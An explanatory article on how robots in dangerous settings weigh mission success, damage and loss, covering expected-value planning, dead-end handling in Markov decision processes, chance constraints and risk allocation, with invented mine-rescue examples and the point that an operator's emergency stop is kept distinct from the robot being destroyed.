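# How robots weigh success, damage and shutdown when they act in danger

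## What a robot has to weigh when it acts in danger

Risk-aware planning is the part of robotics that deals with choosing an action when nobody can tell beforehand whether the action will succeed, damage the robot or destroy it. The problem arises mostly in places too dangerous for people, such as a burning building, a collapsed mine, a nuclear site or a slope that may give way. The choice depends on facts, such as how likely a floor is to hold, and on value judgments, such as how much risk to the robot a delivery of medicine justifies. A planner is a program that uses both to compare possible actions and pick one. LaValle (2020), in *Planners*, also uses the word for a person who does this job.

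Robots in dangerous places fail often. In *Analysis of How Mobile Robots Fail in the Field*, Carlson (2004) gathered 44 failures from 13 studies of ground robots in urban search and rescue and in military operations, and estimated the average time between failures at 6 to 20 hours, depending on what counts as a failure. The estimate is more than twenty years old, and newer robots may well do better.

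### Two meanings of shutdown

People say a robot "shuts down" both when a fire destroys it and when its operator switches it off. These events need separate names because a planner has to treat them differently.

A robot is lost when the danger shuts it down and it cannot carry on. In 2007, responders at the Crandall Canyon mine in Utah, where six miners and three rescue workers died, lowered a camera robot into the mine through a borehole. *Robot Risk-Awareness by Formal Risk Reasoning and Planning* (2019) reports a failure in each of four runs: a fault in the lowering system, a blockage in the borehole, deteriorating sensors, and finally a tangled tether that broke. According to Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, a rock slide had trapped the robot before the tether snapped, and the team never recovered it.

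A commanded stop is a shutdown in which a person orders the robot to halt or switches it off. *Safety of machinery* (2015), a standard from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), requires that a single human action trigger the emergency stop and that the stop override every other function in every operating mode. The machine must then stay stopped until someone resets it by hand, and the reset must not itself start the machine. However, the emergency stop may not impair protective functions such as the release of trapped people, a limit that matters in a rescue. European Union law now has a related rule for self-driving machines. *The new machinery regulation is published*, a summary from the farm-machinery industry association CEMA, describes a supervisor who receives alerts from the machine and can stop or restart it.

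A planner should weigh the loss of the robot against everything else at stake, but a person should be able to press the stop button without having to think about what will follow, as the ISO standard requires. A planner that counted a commanded stop as a loss would favour plans that keep people away from the button, which is a design problem.

### Actions, outcomes and the numbers attached to them

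An action is anything the planner can pick. Poole and Mackworth (2023) point out in *Artificial Intelligence 3e, Lecture 12.1* that doing nothing is often an action, so a robot that waits at the mine entrance has also made a decision with consequences.

An outcome is one of the ways an action can end. For a robot in danger, it has to include both whether the task was done and what state the robot is in. Damage means harm that leaves the robot working, perhaps less well. Global Times' *China's first 1,000°C-resistant firefighting robot dog completes real-world testing* (2026) reports that the robot walked out of its first test with all four feet on fire, according to Guo Shuai, who led the development of its fireproof suit. The suit had protected the body, but the rubber feet had burned. The team changed the rubber, and the robot completed a test at a fire station in Suzhou in November 2026.

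Whether a fault counts as damage or loss depends partly on who can reach the robot. In two of the studies that Carlson examined, technicians could have repaired two-thirds of the failures in the field. In another, 94% of the failures stopped the robot's task until someone repaired it. A fault that takes ten minutes to repair on a training ground therefore amounts to the loss of the robot if it happens in a corridor that no technician can enter.

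Probability is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how likely an outcome is if the planner picks a given action. LaValle's *Nondeterministic vs. Probabilistic Models* (2020) distinguishes a robot that has gathered statistics over many trials from one that has no information about what its surroundings will do. With good statistics, LaValle has the robot minimise its average loss. Without them, he suggests planning for the worst case may be more suitable. He also warns against treating all possibilities as equally likely when data are missing.

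Utility is a number that measures how good or bad an outcome is, on one scale for all outcomes. *One-Off Decisions*, a section of Poole and Mackworth's textbook, uses the example of a delivery robot that may slip and fall down a flight of stairs. The designer gives the best outcome 100 (a quick trip with no extra weight) and the worst 0 (severe damage on a slow trip), then scores every other outcome by comparing it with a lottery between those two. Moderate damage on the short way scores 35 if the designer finds it exactly as good as a 35% chance of the best outcome and a 65% chance of the worst. The end points are a convention, because adding a constant to every utility, or multiplying them all by a positive constant, leaves the preferences unchanged. Negative numbers can stand for losses.

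Expected value is the average utility of an action, with each outcome weighted by its probability:

EV(action) = sum over outcomes of P(outcome | action) × U(outcome)

The delivery robot can wear protective pads, which don't prevent falls but make them less harmful. The probability of a fall on the short way is 0.2, so the expected value is 0.2 × 35 + 0.8 × 95 = 83 with pads and 0.2 × 3 + 0.8 × 100 = 80.6 without them. The pads are worth wearing even though four trips in five go well, because their weight lowers the value of a good trip by only 5 points, while their protection raises the value of a trip with a fall by 32.

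Unlike the delivery robot, which chooses once before it sets out, a robot inside a burning building chooses again at every door. Planners commonly model such step-by-step choices as a Markov decision process, which consists of the possible states and actions, the known probability that each action in a given state leads to each next state, and a reward for every move. In a small example from *Probabilistic Model Checking and Autonomy* (2021), a robot on a grid that tries to go east succeeds with probability 0.6 and otherwise stays where it is. The program looks for the strategy most likely to reach the goal without entering a hazard.

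This model can represent the loss of the robot as a stopping state, which the textbook section *Decision Processes* defines as one in which every action leads straight back to the same state with zero reward. A robot wrecked before it finishes its task is also in a dead end, a state from which it can no longer reach the goal. Because a stopping state gives zero reward, losing the robot forfeits only the reward it would have gone on to earn, unless the designer adds a penalty. That loss can still be considerable. In the simulated exploration missions of *When Information is Worth the Risk* (2026), a robot that fails leaves the rest of its planned path unobserved, so hazards reduce the information the mission gathers even without a penalty for losing the robot.

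A robot can also estimate its chance of completing a whole route by multiplying the chances for each part. *What Must a Model Tell a Planner?* (Iqbal and Kumar, 2026) gives the example of a simulated legged robot with weakened motors, which has a 0.71 chance of getting up a set of stairs, 0.85 of crossing boxes and 0.68 of crossing rough ground. Its chance of completing a direct route across all three is 0.71 × 0.85 × 0.68, or about 0.41, while a detour over six gentle slopes at 0.995 each gives 0.97. This calculation assumes that a knock on the stairs doesn't change the robot's chance of crossing the boxes, which may not be true of a real robot.

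### An invented rescue

The following case and its numbers are invented. A worker is trapped underground and running out of breathable air. A robot can bring air through a short corridor with an unstable roof, or by a longer route that is safer but may be too slow. It can also stay out.

| Outcome | Utility | Short corridor | Long way round | Stay out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Air delivered, robot sound | 100 | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0 |
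| Air delivered, robot damaged | 80 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0 |
| Robot lost, nothing delivered | −60 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0 |
| Back too late, robot sound | 0 | 0 | 0.30 | 1 |

Staying out falls under the last row because the outcome is the same, with the robot undamaged and the worker without air. Damage lowers utility by 20 points, from 100 to 80. The loss penalty, meaning the utility subtracted when the danger destroys the robot, is 60. The worker is equally badly off in the last two rows, so the difference between them comes entirely from what happens to the robot.

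Over a hundred such rescues, taking the short corridor would get air to the worker 75 times and destroy 25 robots, while taking the long way would get air to the worker 65 times and destroy 5. The disagreement is over whether ten more deliveries are worth losing twenty more robots.

The gamble test from the delivery robot helps show what a penalty of 60 for losing the robot implies. Bringing the robot back undamaged but too late scores 0, which is as good as a gamble with a 37.5% chance of a clean delivery and a 62.5% chance of losing the robot without making the delivery, because 0.375 × 100 − 0.625 × 60 = 0. Someone who would refuse that gamble puts the penalty above 60, and someone who would prefer it puts the penalty below 60.

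Sandia Labs' *Gemini-Scout Mine Rescue Vehicle* describes a robot that the United States national laboratory built to enter a mine ahead of the rescuers, report on conditions and bring supplies to trapped miners. In its news release, Sandia lists air packs among the loads the robot can haul. The designers put the electronics in casings that withstand an explosion, so that a spark inside might harm the robot without igniting the gas around the miners.

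The table is simpler than any real mine. It has no row for a robot that delivers the air and is then destroyed on the way out, and it lets the planner choose only once, so the robot can't turn back if the roof begins to creak. It also leaves out the harm that a failing robot can do to others. Global Times notes that lithium batteries may explode above 200°C, so an unprotected robot could endanger the people it came to help.

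### Five views and four questions

Planners given the same numbers from the table can still pick different actions, because they may follow different principles. *When Information is Worth the Risk* likewise changes only the objective in its experiments and keeps the planning method, sensors and hazards fixed, so any difference in behaviour comes from the objective.

In the standard textbook view, the planner picks the action with the highest expected value. Others limit the chance of loss and look for the most useful plan within that limit. *Bi-objective trail-planning for a robot team orienteering in a hazardous environment* (2024) describes work of this kind, in which each robot's probability of surviving the mission must stay above a set threshold. Some engineers would judge a plan by its bad cases, such as the average result over the worst tenth, and Majumdar and Pavone (2017), in *How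 Should a Robot Assess Risk?*, propose axioms that a robot's measure of risk ought to satisfy. A tradition more concerned with ethics puts duties in a fixed order, with the protection of people above the survival of the robot, and weighs risks only among the actions that respect that order. Others would leave the decision to a person. *Integrating Risk in Humanoid Robot Control for Applications in the Nuclear Industry* (2018) recommends telling the remote operator how likely an accident is and letting the operator decide.

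These views differ on four questions, and the most basic is whether the probabilities are reliable. Averages, limits and worst cases all depend on them, and they can change during a mission. Iqbal and Kumar start with a four-legged robot whose front-left knee has lost half its torque. The damage changes the robot's chances on the stairs and the detour, so a table of probabilities that was right at the entrance may be wrong after the first fall.

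People also disagree about what the robot's own survival is worth. *Integrating Risk in Humanoid Robot Control* treats risk as the probability of an accident multiplied by the expected loss, and concedes that the expected loss is subjective. In November 2010 a robot broke down in the Pike River mine in New Zealand while 29 miners were missing. CRASAR's *Pike River Mine robots fails* (2010), a post from a centre for rescue robotics, acknowledged that a robot can fail in many ways but said that one success could save 29 lives. The purchase price of a robot seems trivial by comparison. But a wrecked robot cannot make a second attempt, and if it is the only one on site, losing it may also lead to deaths.

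A robot also has to decide when to step in to protect someone. That decision is easy in the invented rescue, because the worker needs the air, the rescuers want it delivered and only the robot is at risk. It is much harder if the robot has to push someone out of danger, if nobody has asked it to act, or if helping one person puts another at risk.

People also need to be able to read and check the calculation. A table with four rows fits on a card, but larger problems quickly become too big to check by hand. *Decision Processes* describes a grid of only 100 squares with four possible moves, which already allows 4^100, or about 10^60, policies. No rescuer could go through them all. An operator with a minute to approve a route needs a short explanation of why the planner chose it, and that explanation has to match what the planner computed.

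## Choosing the highest expected value

In the invented rescue, the three actions have the following expected values.

| Action | Calculation | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Short corridor | 0.55 × 100 + 0.20 × 80 − 0.25 × 60 | 56 |
| Long way round | 0.60 × 100 + 0.05 × 80 − 0.05 × 60 + 0.30 × 0 | 61 |
| Stay out | 1 × 0 | 0 |

A planner that follows the standard textbook view therefore sends the robot the long way round, because the corridor earns 7 more points from deliveries but loses 12 more from wrecked robots.

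### The case for a single scale

The main argument for this rule is consistency. *One-Off Decisions* lists three assumptions behind it: the robot knows which actions it can carry out, a probability distribution can describe the effects of each action, and utilities express preferences. The textbook concludes that if these hold and the robot chooses only once, a rational agent should pick the action with the highest expected utility.

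The reasoning builds on the lottery test that designers use to set utilities. Someone who accepts that test can replace every outcome of an action with an equivalent lottery between the best outcome and the worst, which makes the whole action equivalent to one such lottery. In the rescue, the best outcome is a clean delivery and the worst is a lost robot. Taking the short corridor is equivalent to a 72.5% chance of a clean delivery, the long way to 75.6%, and staying out to 37.5%. Anyone who prefers a clean delivery to a lost robot should choose the action with the highest of these chances. Ranking the actions by expected value gives the same order, because utility is this chance on a different scale.

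Choosing a route also implies a penalty for losing the robot. Given the probabilities in the table, a rescue team that sends its robot the long way is acting as if that penalty were at least 35 points. If the team writes the number down, other people can dispute it.

Choosing the highest expected value also covers cases that would otherwise need separate instructions. The delivery robot in *One-Off Decisions* can avoid the stairs by taking a longer route, on which it has an accident once in a hundred trips instead of once in five. Protective pads raise the expected value of the short route but lower that of the long one, from 79.2 to 74.55. The best plan is the short route with pads, which has an expected value of 83. A robot instructed to take the safest route or never to wear pads would miss that plan.

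Small errors in the numbers usually do little harm. *A decision-theoretic approach to reliable message delivery*, which applies the method to messages between computers, points out that when a small change in the estimates reverses a decision, the two options have roughly equal expected utility. Suppose the true chance of losing the robot in the short corridor is 21% instead of 25%, and the chance of a clean delivery is 4 percentage points higher. The corridor then scores 62.4, only 1.4 points more than the long way, which a planner using the old figure would choose. Large errors can do more harm, and two routes with similar average scores can still destroy very different numbers of robots.

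### Break-even prices

The penalty for losing the robot is the most disputable number in the table, so we can leave it as a variable, L. The short corridor is then worth 71 − 0.25L and the long way 64 − 0.05L. The two are equal when L is 35. Below 35, the corridor is worth more because its extra deliveries outweigh its extra wrecks. The long way is worth more than staying out, which has a value of 0, until L reaches 1,280.

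An owner who keeps the robot out of the mine therefore values it at more than 1,280 points, nearly thirteen times the value of a clean delivery. Anyone who values the robot between 35 and 1,280 points would send it by the same route, so two people who value it at 60 and 1,000 don't need to agree on a figure before it leaves. The break-even points show how precise the value has to be, though not how to choose it.

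### Choosing again at every step

To let the robot reconsider on the way, a planner that uses a Markov decision process needs a value for every state the robot might reach. The Bellman equation, which takes its name from the mathematician Richard Bellman, defines these values in terms of one another:

V(s) = max over a of [ R(s, a) + sum over s′ of P(s′ | s, a) × V(s′) ]

Here s is the current state, a is an action, R(s, a) is the immediate reward and s′ is a possible next state. The value of a state is the reward for the best action now plus the average value of the states that action can lead to. In value iteration, the planner starts with a guess for the value of every state and applies the equation repeatedly until the values converge.

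A warning sign in the short corridor shows the value of the extra choice. Suppose the roof creaks on one trip in four, and the robot hears it in time to back out safely. If the roof stays quiet, the chances are 0.70 for a clean delivery, 0.25 for a delivery with damage and 0.05 for a lost robot. If it creaks and the robot continues, they are 0.10, 0.05 and 0.85. Averaged over all trips, these chances match the corridor's row in the original table.

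The planner works backwards from the warning. Continuing is worth 87 under a quiet roof and −37 under a creaking one. Turning back is worth 0, because by then it is too late to take the long way. The robot should therefore turn back if the roof creaks, which makes the corridor worth 0.75 × 87 + 0.25 × 0 = 65.25, compared with 61 for the long way. With the option to turn back, the corridor gets air to the worker in 71% of trips and wrecks the robot in under 4%, both better than the long way. A planner that ignored this option would have chosen the long way.

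Planners with a fixed destination often count costs instead of rewards. The equation keeps its form, with a minimum in place of the maximum and a cost of zero at the goal:

J(s) = min over a of [ C(s, a) + sum over s′ of P(s′ | s, a) × J(s′) ]

*Risk-Aware Motion Planning and Control under Unknown Dynamics with Hybrid Observations* (2026) uses this version and makes two standard assumptions about policies, which are rules that assign an action to every state. The first is that at least one policy is certain to reach the goal. The second is that every policy that might not reach it has an infinite expected cost from at least one starting state. The trapped worker's case violates the first assumption, because every route into the mine can fail.

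### When the goal may be out of reach

A robot in a dead end goes on adding costs without ever arriving. If every policy has some chance of ending there, every policy can have an infinite expected cost, and the planner has no basis for choosing among them. Kolobov, Mausam and Weld (2012), in *A Theory of Goal-Oriented MDPs with Dead Ends*, offered two ways out, one with a finite penalty for failure and one with an infinite penalty. (MDP is short for Markov decision process.)

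The obvious finite version charges a penalty D when the robot enters a dead end and then stops the process. Kolobov and colleagues found a paradox in it. Take a state with only one available action, which reaches the goal with a small probability ε, leads to a dead end otherwise, and costs ε × (D + 1). The expected cost of that state is

ε × (D + 1) + (1 − ε) × D = D + ε

When D is 100 and ε is 0.1, the action costs 10.1 and the state's total cost is 100.1, while a dead end costs 100. The robot would therefore rate a state from which it could still succeed as worse than a dead end. Raising D doesn't help, because the difference is always ε.

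They therefore changed the definition. Whenever the expected cost of carrying on reaches D, the robot pays D and gives up:

J(s) = min { D, min over a of [ C(s, a) + sum over s′ of P(s′ | s, a) × J(s′) ] }

This is equivalent to adding an action, "give up", that has a cost of D and ends the task. Ordinary planning methods then work again, because the robot can always finish by giving up. In the rescue, subtracting each utility from 100 turns it into a cost, so a clean delivery has a cost of 0 and calling off the attempt has a cost of 100. Continuing under the creaking roof has an average cost of 137, so the robot gives up.

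The model applies the same penalty D for not reaching the goal whether the robot gives up at the mine entrance or ends up under the rubble. A designer who also cares about the robot has to account for its loss separately, by including it in the cost of the actions that risk it. In the rescue, the total penalty for a wreck is 160 points, 100 for the failed delivery and 60 for the robot.

For the infinite penalty, Kolobov and colleagues use the example of climbers on Mount Everest, for whom the price of their own lives can count as infinite. Averages are useless here, so the planner works in two stages. It first finds the highest achievable chance of reaching the goal from each state:

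P*(s) = max over a of [ sum over s′ of P(s′ | s, a) × P*(s′) ], with P* = 1 at the goal

It then discards every action that falls short of that chance, and among the rest it picks the policy with the lowest average cost over successful attempts. Cost only breaks ties, so it prefers a plan with a 75.1% chance of success to one with 75%, no matter how much longer it takes.

In the rescue, this rule sends the robot into the short corridor, where it is more likely to deliver the air, even though that corridor destroys five times as many robots. The rule's infinite penalty applies to failing to reach the worker, and the robot's survival counts only as a means of reaching the worker. If the designer made the robot's survival the goal, the same rule would keep it outside.

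Kolobov and colleagues proved that the two models agree once D is large enough. Below that threshold, the finite model can rate actions with very different risks as equally good. In their example, one action costs 3 and always reaches the goal, while another costs 1 and ends in a dead end half the time. With D at 4, both have an expected cost of 3, so the planner has no reason to prefer the action that always succeeds.

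They then compared the models on 21 problems from planning competitions. With D at 500, the finite model gave the same policy as the infinite one on every problem, at least ten times faster. They know of no principled way to choose D, though they say a suitable value is usually easy to guess. That may be true of competition problems, which have clearly defined costs, but it is less clear for a mine.

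Later researchers questioned how these models treat failure. In *Efficient solutions for stochastic shortest path problems with dead ends*, Trevizan, Teichteil-Königsbuch and Thiébaux argued that existing extensions lacked either theoretical robustness or practical efficiency. *Resilient Strategies for Stochastic Systems* (2026) describes an alternative that still puts the chance of success first but also counts the costs of failed attempts, up to the point where the goal is out of reach. If a robot works for an hour before the goal becomes unreachable, that hour counts against the plan.

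Otsubo (2024), in *Stochastic Shortest Path Problem with Failure Probability*, also argued that a finite penalty makes it hard to tell what chance of failure the resulting policy will have, and that a planner that always maximises the chance of success may be too cautious. Otsubo instead looked for the lowest-cost policy with a failure probability of at most 5%, and tested it on a simulated robot steering around two obstacles with imprecise control. Over 100,000 runs, the most cautious policy collided 9 times, and its successful trips had an average cost of 19.3. The policy with the 5% limit took a tighter path more often. Its average cost was lower, at 16.1, but it collided about 3,000 times.

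A planner that maximises expected value could make the same choice if its designer assigned a penalty to collisions. The faster policy saves about 3.2 units per successful trip and adds about three collisions per hundred trips, so it is better on average if the penalty for a collision is below a threshold somewhat over 100 units. With a limit, the designer doesn't have to set that penalty, though choosing 5% over 1% is also a judgment about how bad a collision is.

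*An Exact Algorithm to Make a Trade-Off between Cost and Probability* stays closer to expected utility. It ranks attempts that reach the goal above those that don't, but doesn't require the highest possible chance of success. The drawback is that the best action may depend on the robot's history as well as its current state. Two robots at the same junction, in the same condition, might have to act differently because one incurred a higher cost getting there.

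### Choosing a less harmful way to fail

A planner can also improve a plan by making its failures less severe. Suppose that on both routes a stronger casing turned one in five losses into a delivery with damage. The expected value of the short corridor would rise from 56 to 63, and that of the long way from 61 to 62.4. The corridor would then be the better choice, even though its roof was no safer.

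For self-driving cars, *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* (2026) similarly defines the risk of a collision as its expected severity, averaged over the possible positions, headings and speeds of the other road user.

Nguyen, Ghani and colleagues (2026), in *Failing Gracefully*, applied the idea to household robots that drop or spill things. They assume that some failures are inevitable and consider where the damage would land. Their method treats the robot's body, the object it carries and the contents of that object as separate hazards, since a bowl of hot soup can hurt someone in more than one way. The planner should minimise, over the whole movement,

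motion cost + w × sum of P(harm | failure) × severity

where the sum covers every pairing of a hazard with a person or object nearby, and w sets how much harm counts against efficiency. To estimate the probability of harm, the method checks how far the carried object overlaps, seen from above, with whatever lies beneath it.

In the test, a simulated robot arm moved one object on top of another across a table. Fragile items on the table had a severity of 10 and ordinary ones 2. Nguyen and colleagues scored four paths with w set to 1, then ran each path 60 times with a 25% chance per run that the arm would drop its load at a random moment.

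| Path | Motion cost | Predicted harm | Total | Harm observed in simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.567 | 0.347 | 1.914 | 3.33 |
| 2 | 1.280 | 0.430 | 1.710 | 5.60 |
| 3 | 1.359 | 0.363 | 1.722 | 0.40 |
| 4 | 1.958 | 0.236 | 2.194 | 0.27 |

The method correctly predicted which path would do the most harm and which the least, but it put paths 1 and 3 in the wrong order and badly understated the differences. The worst path's predicted harm is less than twice that of the best, while its observed harm is about twenty times as high. Path 2 has the best total score because its movement is slightly shorter, although it did fourteen times as much harm as path 3. Setting w above about 1.2 would have given path 3 the best score.

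At a 25% failure rate, 60 runs produce only about 15 drops, so a few unlucky ones could account for much of the observed harm. Nguyen and colleagues simulated only dropped objects, and they scored finished paths but have not yet built the method into a planner. Their formula also omits the probability that the robot fails, which a full expected-value calculation would include. A planner that used the formula alone could not weigh a path on which the robot rarely fails against one on which it often fails harmlessly.

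The most developed work on harm to the robot itself concerns humanoid robots, which fall easily and are expensive to repair. *SafeFall* (2025) uses a small neural network to monitor for falls. A protective routine stays inactive until the network predicts an unavoidable fall, then takes control and moves the robot to limit damage to its hardware. On a real humanoid, the Unitree G1, the system did significantly better than leaving falls unprotected.

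Cutting power is a poor default for a falling robot. *Unified Humanoid Fall-Safety Policy from a Few Demonstrations* (2025) compared several ways of falling, and a robot that cut power to its joints had the highest accelerations and joint forces, with repeated impact peaks above 400 newtons. A person who stops a walking robot by cutting its power may therefore damage it.

Padding helps here much as it does in the textbook example. *Soft Responsive Materials Enhance Humanoid Safety* (2026) fitted a humanoid with soft protectors and trained it to land on them first. The robot fell repeatedly without structural damage, but according to the paper, reliable protection across many kinds of falls will need larger and more varied training data.

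### Rare disasters

Critics of expected value object that an average can hide a rare disaster. *A decision-theoretic approach to reliable message delivery* describes a choice between a guaranteed utility of 100 and an action with an expected utility of 101 but a real chance of yielding 0. Many people would take the guarantee, especially if they doubted the estimates.

Defenders reply that such cases assign the disaster the wrong utility. Averaging money or minutes does ignore how much worse a very bad result may be, but utilities are supposed to include that. *The Optimality of Satisficing Solutions* (2013) illustrates the point with a puzzle solver who can have a solution in 55 moves or gamble on getting one in 10 moves or 90. If the solver dreads the 90-move result, it gets a very low utility, and the calculation recommends the safe option. If the solver sees little difference between 55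 and 90 moves, the same calculation recommends the gamble. On this view, a person who set the utilities by the lottery test and still prefers the sure 100 has contradicted their own answers.

Choosing the highest expected value depends on people scoring the outcomes correctly, and the evidence on that is discouraging. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) examined published reward functions, the formulas that score a driving program while it learns. It compared a car that drives halfway to its destination and crashes with a car that stays parked. Of the nine functions that allowed the comparison, seven gave the crash the higher score.

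The paper then calculated how many kilometres per collision would make driving as good as staying parked, which is a version of the gamble test for how bad it is to lose a robot. Even under the strictest of the nine functions, driving would have scored better than staying parked for a car that crashed 2,000 times as often as the paper's rough estimate for a drunk 16- or 17-year-old. One of the nine came from a racing game, where road safety doesn't matter, and newer designs may be better.

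A program that faces a heavy penalty early in training may learn never to move, so the paper suggests starting with a low collision penalty and raising it to its true value as the driving improves. It also warns against counting the same harm twice. For example, if a designer penalises both collisions and repair costs, both penalties include damage to the car.

A correct penalty can also be so large that the decision depends almost entirely on it. Suppose the long way in the rescue passes a pocket of gas, which the robot ignites once in a thousand trips, killing the worker. A penalty of 1,000 points for the explosion lowers the long way's average by only 1 point, so it is still the better choice. The short corridor becomes better only when the penalty exceeds 5,000 points, fifty times the value of a clean delivery. The choice then depends on a tiny probability that nobody has measured and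 a penalty that few people would feel able to set.

Some people would refuse to put a finite penalty on a death. The lottery argument assumes that any outcome, however bad, becomes an acceptable risk once its probability is small enough. Someone who thinks that no number of deliveries could justify any added chance of killing a person rejects that assumption, so no finite penalty can represent their view. An infinite penalty doesn't help either, because every action with some chance of a death would score minus infinity, and averages could no longer rank those actions. Kolobov and colleagues met the same difficulty with the climbers on Everest. They solved it by comparing plans first on the chance of disaster and then on cost, instead of averaging the two.

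## Setting a limit on the chance of loss

Someone who cannot say how bad losing the robot would be may still be able to say how often they would accept it. They might tolerate one loss in ten missions but not one in four. A person sets the highest acceptable probability of a specific bad event, and the planner searches for the most useful plan that stays within it. Engineers call this limit a chance constraint.

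In the rescue, the robot has a 25% chance of being destroyed in the short corridor and a 5% chance on the long way. A limit of 10% rules out the corridor, and the robot takes the long way because staying out delivers nothing. A limit of 2% rules out both routes, so the robot stays out. Since the limit protects the robot, the planner can leave the robot's loss out of the scores. The corridor then scores 71 and the long way 64, so the robot takes the corridor if the limit is 25% or more.

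| Limit on the chance of loss | Choice | Penalties for loss that give the same choice |
|---|---|---|
| Below 5% | Stay out | Above 1,280 |
| From 5% to just under 25% | Long way round | 35 to 1,280 |
| 25% or more | Short corridor | Below 35 |

An advantage of a limit is that the owner knows what it guarantees. In *Probabilistic Planning for Continuous Dynamic Systems under Bounded Risk*, Ono, Williams and Blackmore (2013) object, as Otsubo does, that a penalty for failure cannot guarantee any bound on its probability. Tech Briefs, an engineering magazine, calls such penalties arbitrary. Limits are also familiar, since industries such as aviation often state their safety requirements as target failure probabilities, as Moss, Jamgochian and colleagues (2024) point out in *ConstrainedZero*.

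### One limit for a whole mission

A mission has many steps, and the limit has to cover all of them together:

P(the robot survives step 1 and step 2 and … and step N) ≥ 1 − Δ

Here Δ is the highest acceptable probability of loss. A mission can have several such limits. In an example from Ono and colleagues, a small automated aircraft flies a passenger from Provincetown to Bedford in Massachusetts, with a detour over a scenic area. The chance of failing to follow the itinerary must stay below 1%, and the chance of entering a storm or a no-fly zone must stay below 0.0001%.

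Calculating the joint probability exactly is hard when the robot's position is uncertain at every step, so planners often use a simpler bound, known as Boole's inequality. The chance of losing the robot at some point is never more than the sum of the chances at each step:

P(loss at some step) ≤ δ₁ + δ₂ + … + δ_N

Two steps with a 0.05 chance of loss each give a bound of 0.10. If the steps are independent, the true figure is 1 − 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.0975. The planner therefore overestimates the risk, but only very slightly when the risks are small. With a limit of 1%, Ono and colleagues estimate that the true chance of failure is about 0.99%, again assuming independence.

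The bound is much looser when the risks at different steps share a single cause. Suppose one loose slab hangs over ten steps of the route and has a 1% chance of falling, which would wreck the robot at any of those steps. A planner that adds this 1% at every step gets 10%, although the true risk is 1%. Ono and colleagues expect the bound to be closer to the true risk in most practical cases, because hitting one obstacle usually has little to do with hitting another.

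*Robot Risk-Awareness by Formal Risk Reasoning and Planning* multiplies the chances of surviving each step, given the steps before it, instead of adding up the risks of separate steps. It does this because the risk of a sharp turn depends on the movements just before it, and the risk of a snagged tether depends on the whole route so far. This makes the search harder, because the safest route to a far room may no longer include the safest route to the doorway on the way there. The paper's planner looks back two steps and cannot guarantee the safest route when the risk depends on more of the past.

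Boole's inequality holds even when the steps depend on one another. The limit calculated from it is unreliable, though, when the step probabilities are wrong, as they may be once the robot is damaged.

### Spending risk where it buys most

Because the bound is a sum, the planner can divide the allowed risk among the steps in any proportion. Ono and Williams developed this idea, called risk allocation, in 2008. Ono and colleagues explain it with a racing driver who must keep the chance of hitting a wall below 0.1%. Driving close to the wall shortens the path at a corner but saves no time on a straight, so a good driver keeps a narrow margin at the corner and a wide one on the straights.

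In an invented case, a robot must cross a hall full of rubble and then a straight gallery to reach a worker whose air will last 17 minutes. The owner allows a 10% chance of losing the robot. Accepting more risk lets the robot take a more direct route, which helps a great deal in the hall but very little in the gallery.

| Risk allowed | Time in the hall | Time in the gallery |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 14 minutes | 9 minutes |
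| 5% | 10 minutes | 8 minutes |
| 9% | 7 minutes | 7.5 minutes |

With the risk split evenly at 5% each, the trip takes 18 minutes, which is a minute too long. Allowing 9% in the hall and 1% in the gallery cuts the trip to 16 minutes, so the robot arrives in time under the same total limit. Moving four percentage points of risk to the hall saves three minutes there and adds one in the gallery. The planner should keep shifting risk until a further shift would save no time.

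To plan an actual path, the method turns each share of risk into a distance. If the robot's sideways error follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ, a chance δ of touching a wall requires a margin of

m(δ) = σ × z(δ)

where z(δ) is the number of standard deviations that the error exceeds with probability δ. With σ at 10 centimetres, a 5% share requires a margin of about 16 centimetres, a 1% share 23 and a 9% share 13. The planner then treats the walls as that much thicker and solves an ordinary path problem. When nobody can vouch for the bell curve, the margin can come from data on how far a robot strays from its planned path, as in *Conformal Constraint Tightening for Chance-Constrained Motion Planning with Unknown Dynamics* (2026).

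Kuwata, Pavone and Balaram applied the idea to a Mars mission in *A Risk-Constrained Multi-Stage Decision Making Approach*. They modelled a rover's landing and drive as four successive decisions, and looked for the shortest drive that kept the chance of mission failure below a set bound. Standard step-by-step planning can't handle this bound directly, because it works with limits on quantities that add up from step to step, and the chance of failing at some point in the mission isn't such a quantity. Ono, Pavone and colleagues devised a method for this problem in *Chance-Constrained Dynamic Programming with Application to Risk-Aware Robotic Space Exploration*. Tech Briefs describes a simulated Mars landing that used an algorithm of this kind with real landscape data from an orbiter.

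### Survival limits for a team

An owner with several robots may be willing to lose some of them, though not without restraint. Jorgensen, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *The Team Surviving Orienteers Problem*, consider a team that delivers aid to sites in a war zone, where each road carries a known chance of destroying the robot that takes it. The name refers to orienteering, in which a competitor tries to visit as many checkpoints as possible on a limited budget. The planner solves

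maximise: sum over sites j of d_j × P(at least one robot reaches site j)

subject to: P(robot k completes its route) ≥ p_s, for every robot k

where d_j is the importance of site j and p_s is the survival probability that each robot must meet. A robot's chance of completing its route is the product of the survival chances of its roads.

In a small example, two robots start from one of five sites, and each must have at least a 0.75 probability of returning. Both routes pass through site 5, which each robot reaches with probability 0.96, so the chance that at least one arrives is 1 − 0.04 × 0.04 = 0.9984. One robot visits 3.88 sites on average, and two visit 4.905. A third could add at most 0.095 of a site. In general, the more robots a team already has, the less another one adds.

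Planning all the routes at once quickly becomes unmanageable, so Jorgensen and colleagues plan one robot's route at a time. They first calculate the highest probability of reaching each site by any permitted route. They then find the route with the highest total value, where each site's value is its importance multiplied by that probability. Before planning the next robot's route, they reduce the value of every site on this one to reflect the chance that a robot has already reached it. One robot has a 96% chance of reaching site 5, for example, so the site keeps only 4% of its value and later routes gain little by including it.

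Each route search is a standard orienteering problem. Taking logarithms turns the product of the roads' survival probabilities into a sum, so a required survival probability of 0.75 becomes a budget of −ln 0.75, or about 0.29, and a road with a survival probability of 0.98 uses up about 0.02.

The method guarantees routes worth at least a fraction 1 − e^(−p_s/λ) of the best possible value for the same team and limit. Here p_s is the survival requirement, and λ measures the quality of the route search and equals 1 when the search is exact. With an exact search, the guaranteed fraction is 61% at a survival requirement of 0.95 and 53% at 0.75. It falls as the requirement loosens because the method scores every site as if it had its best possible chance of a visit, and the actual chance on a risky route can be much lower.

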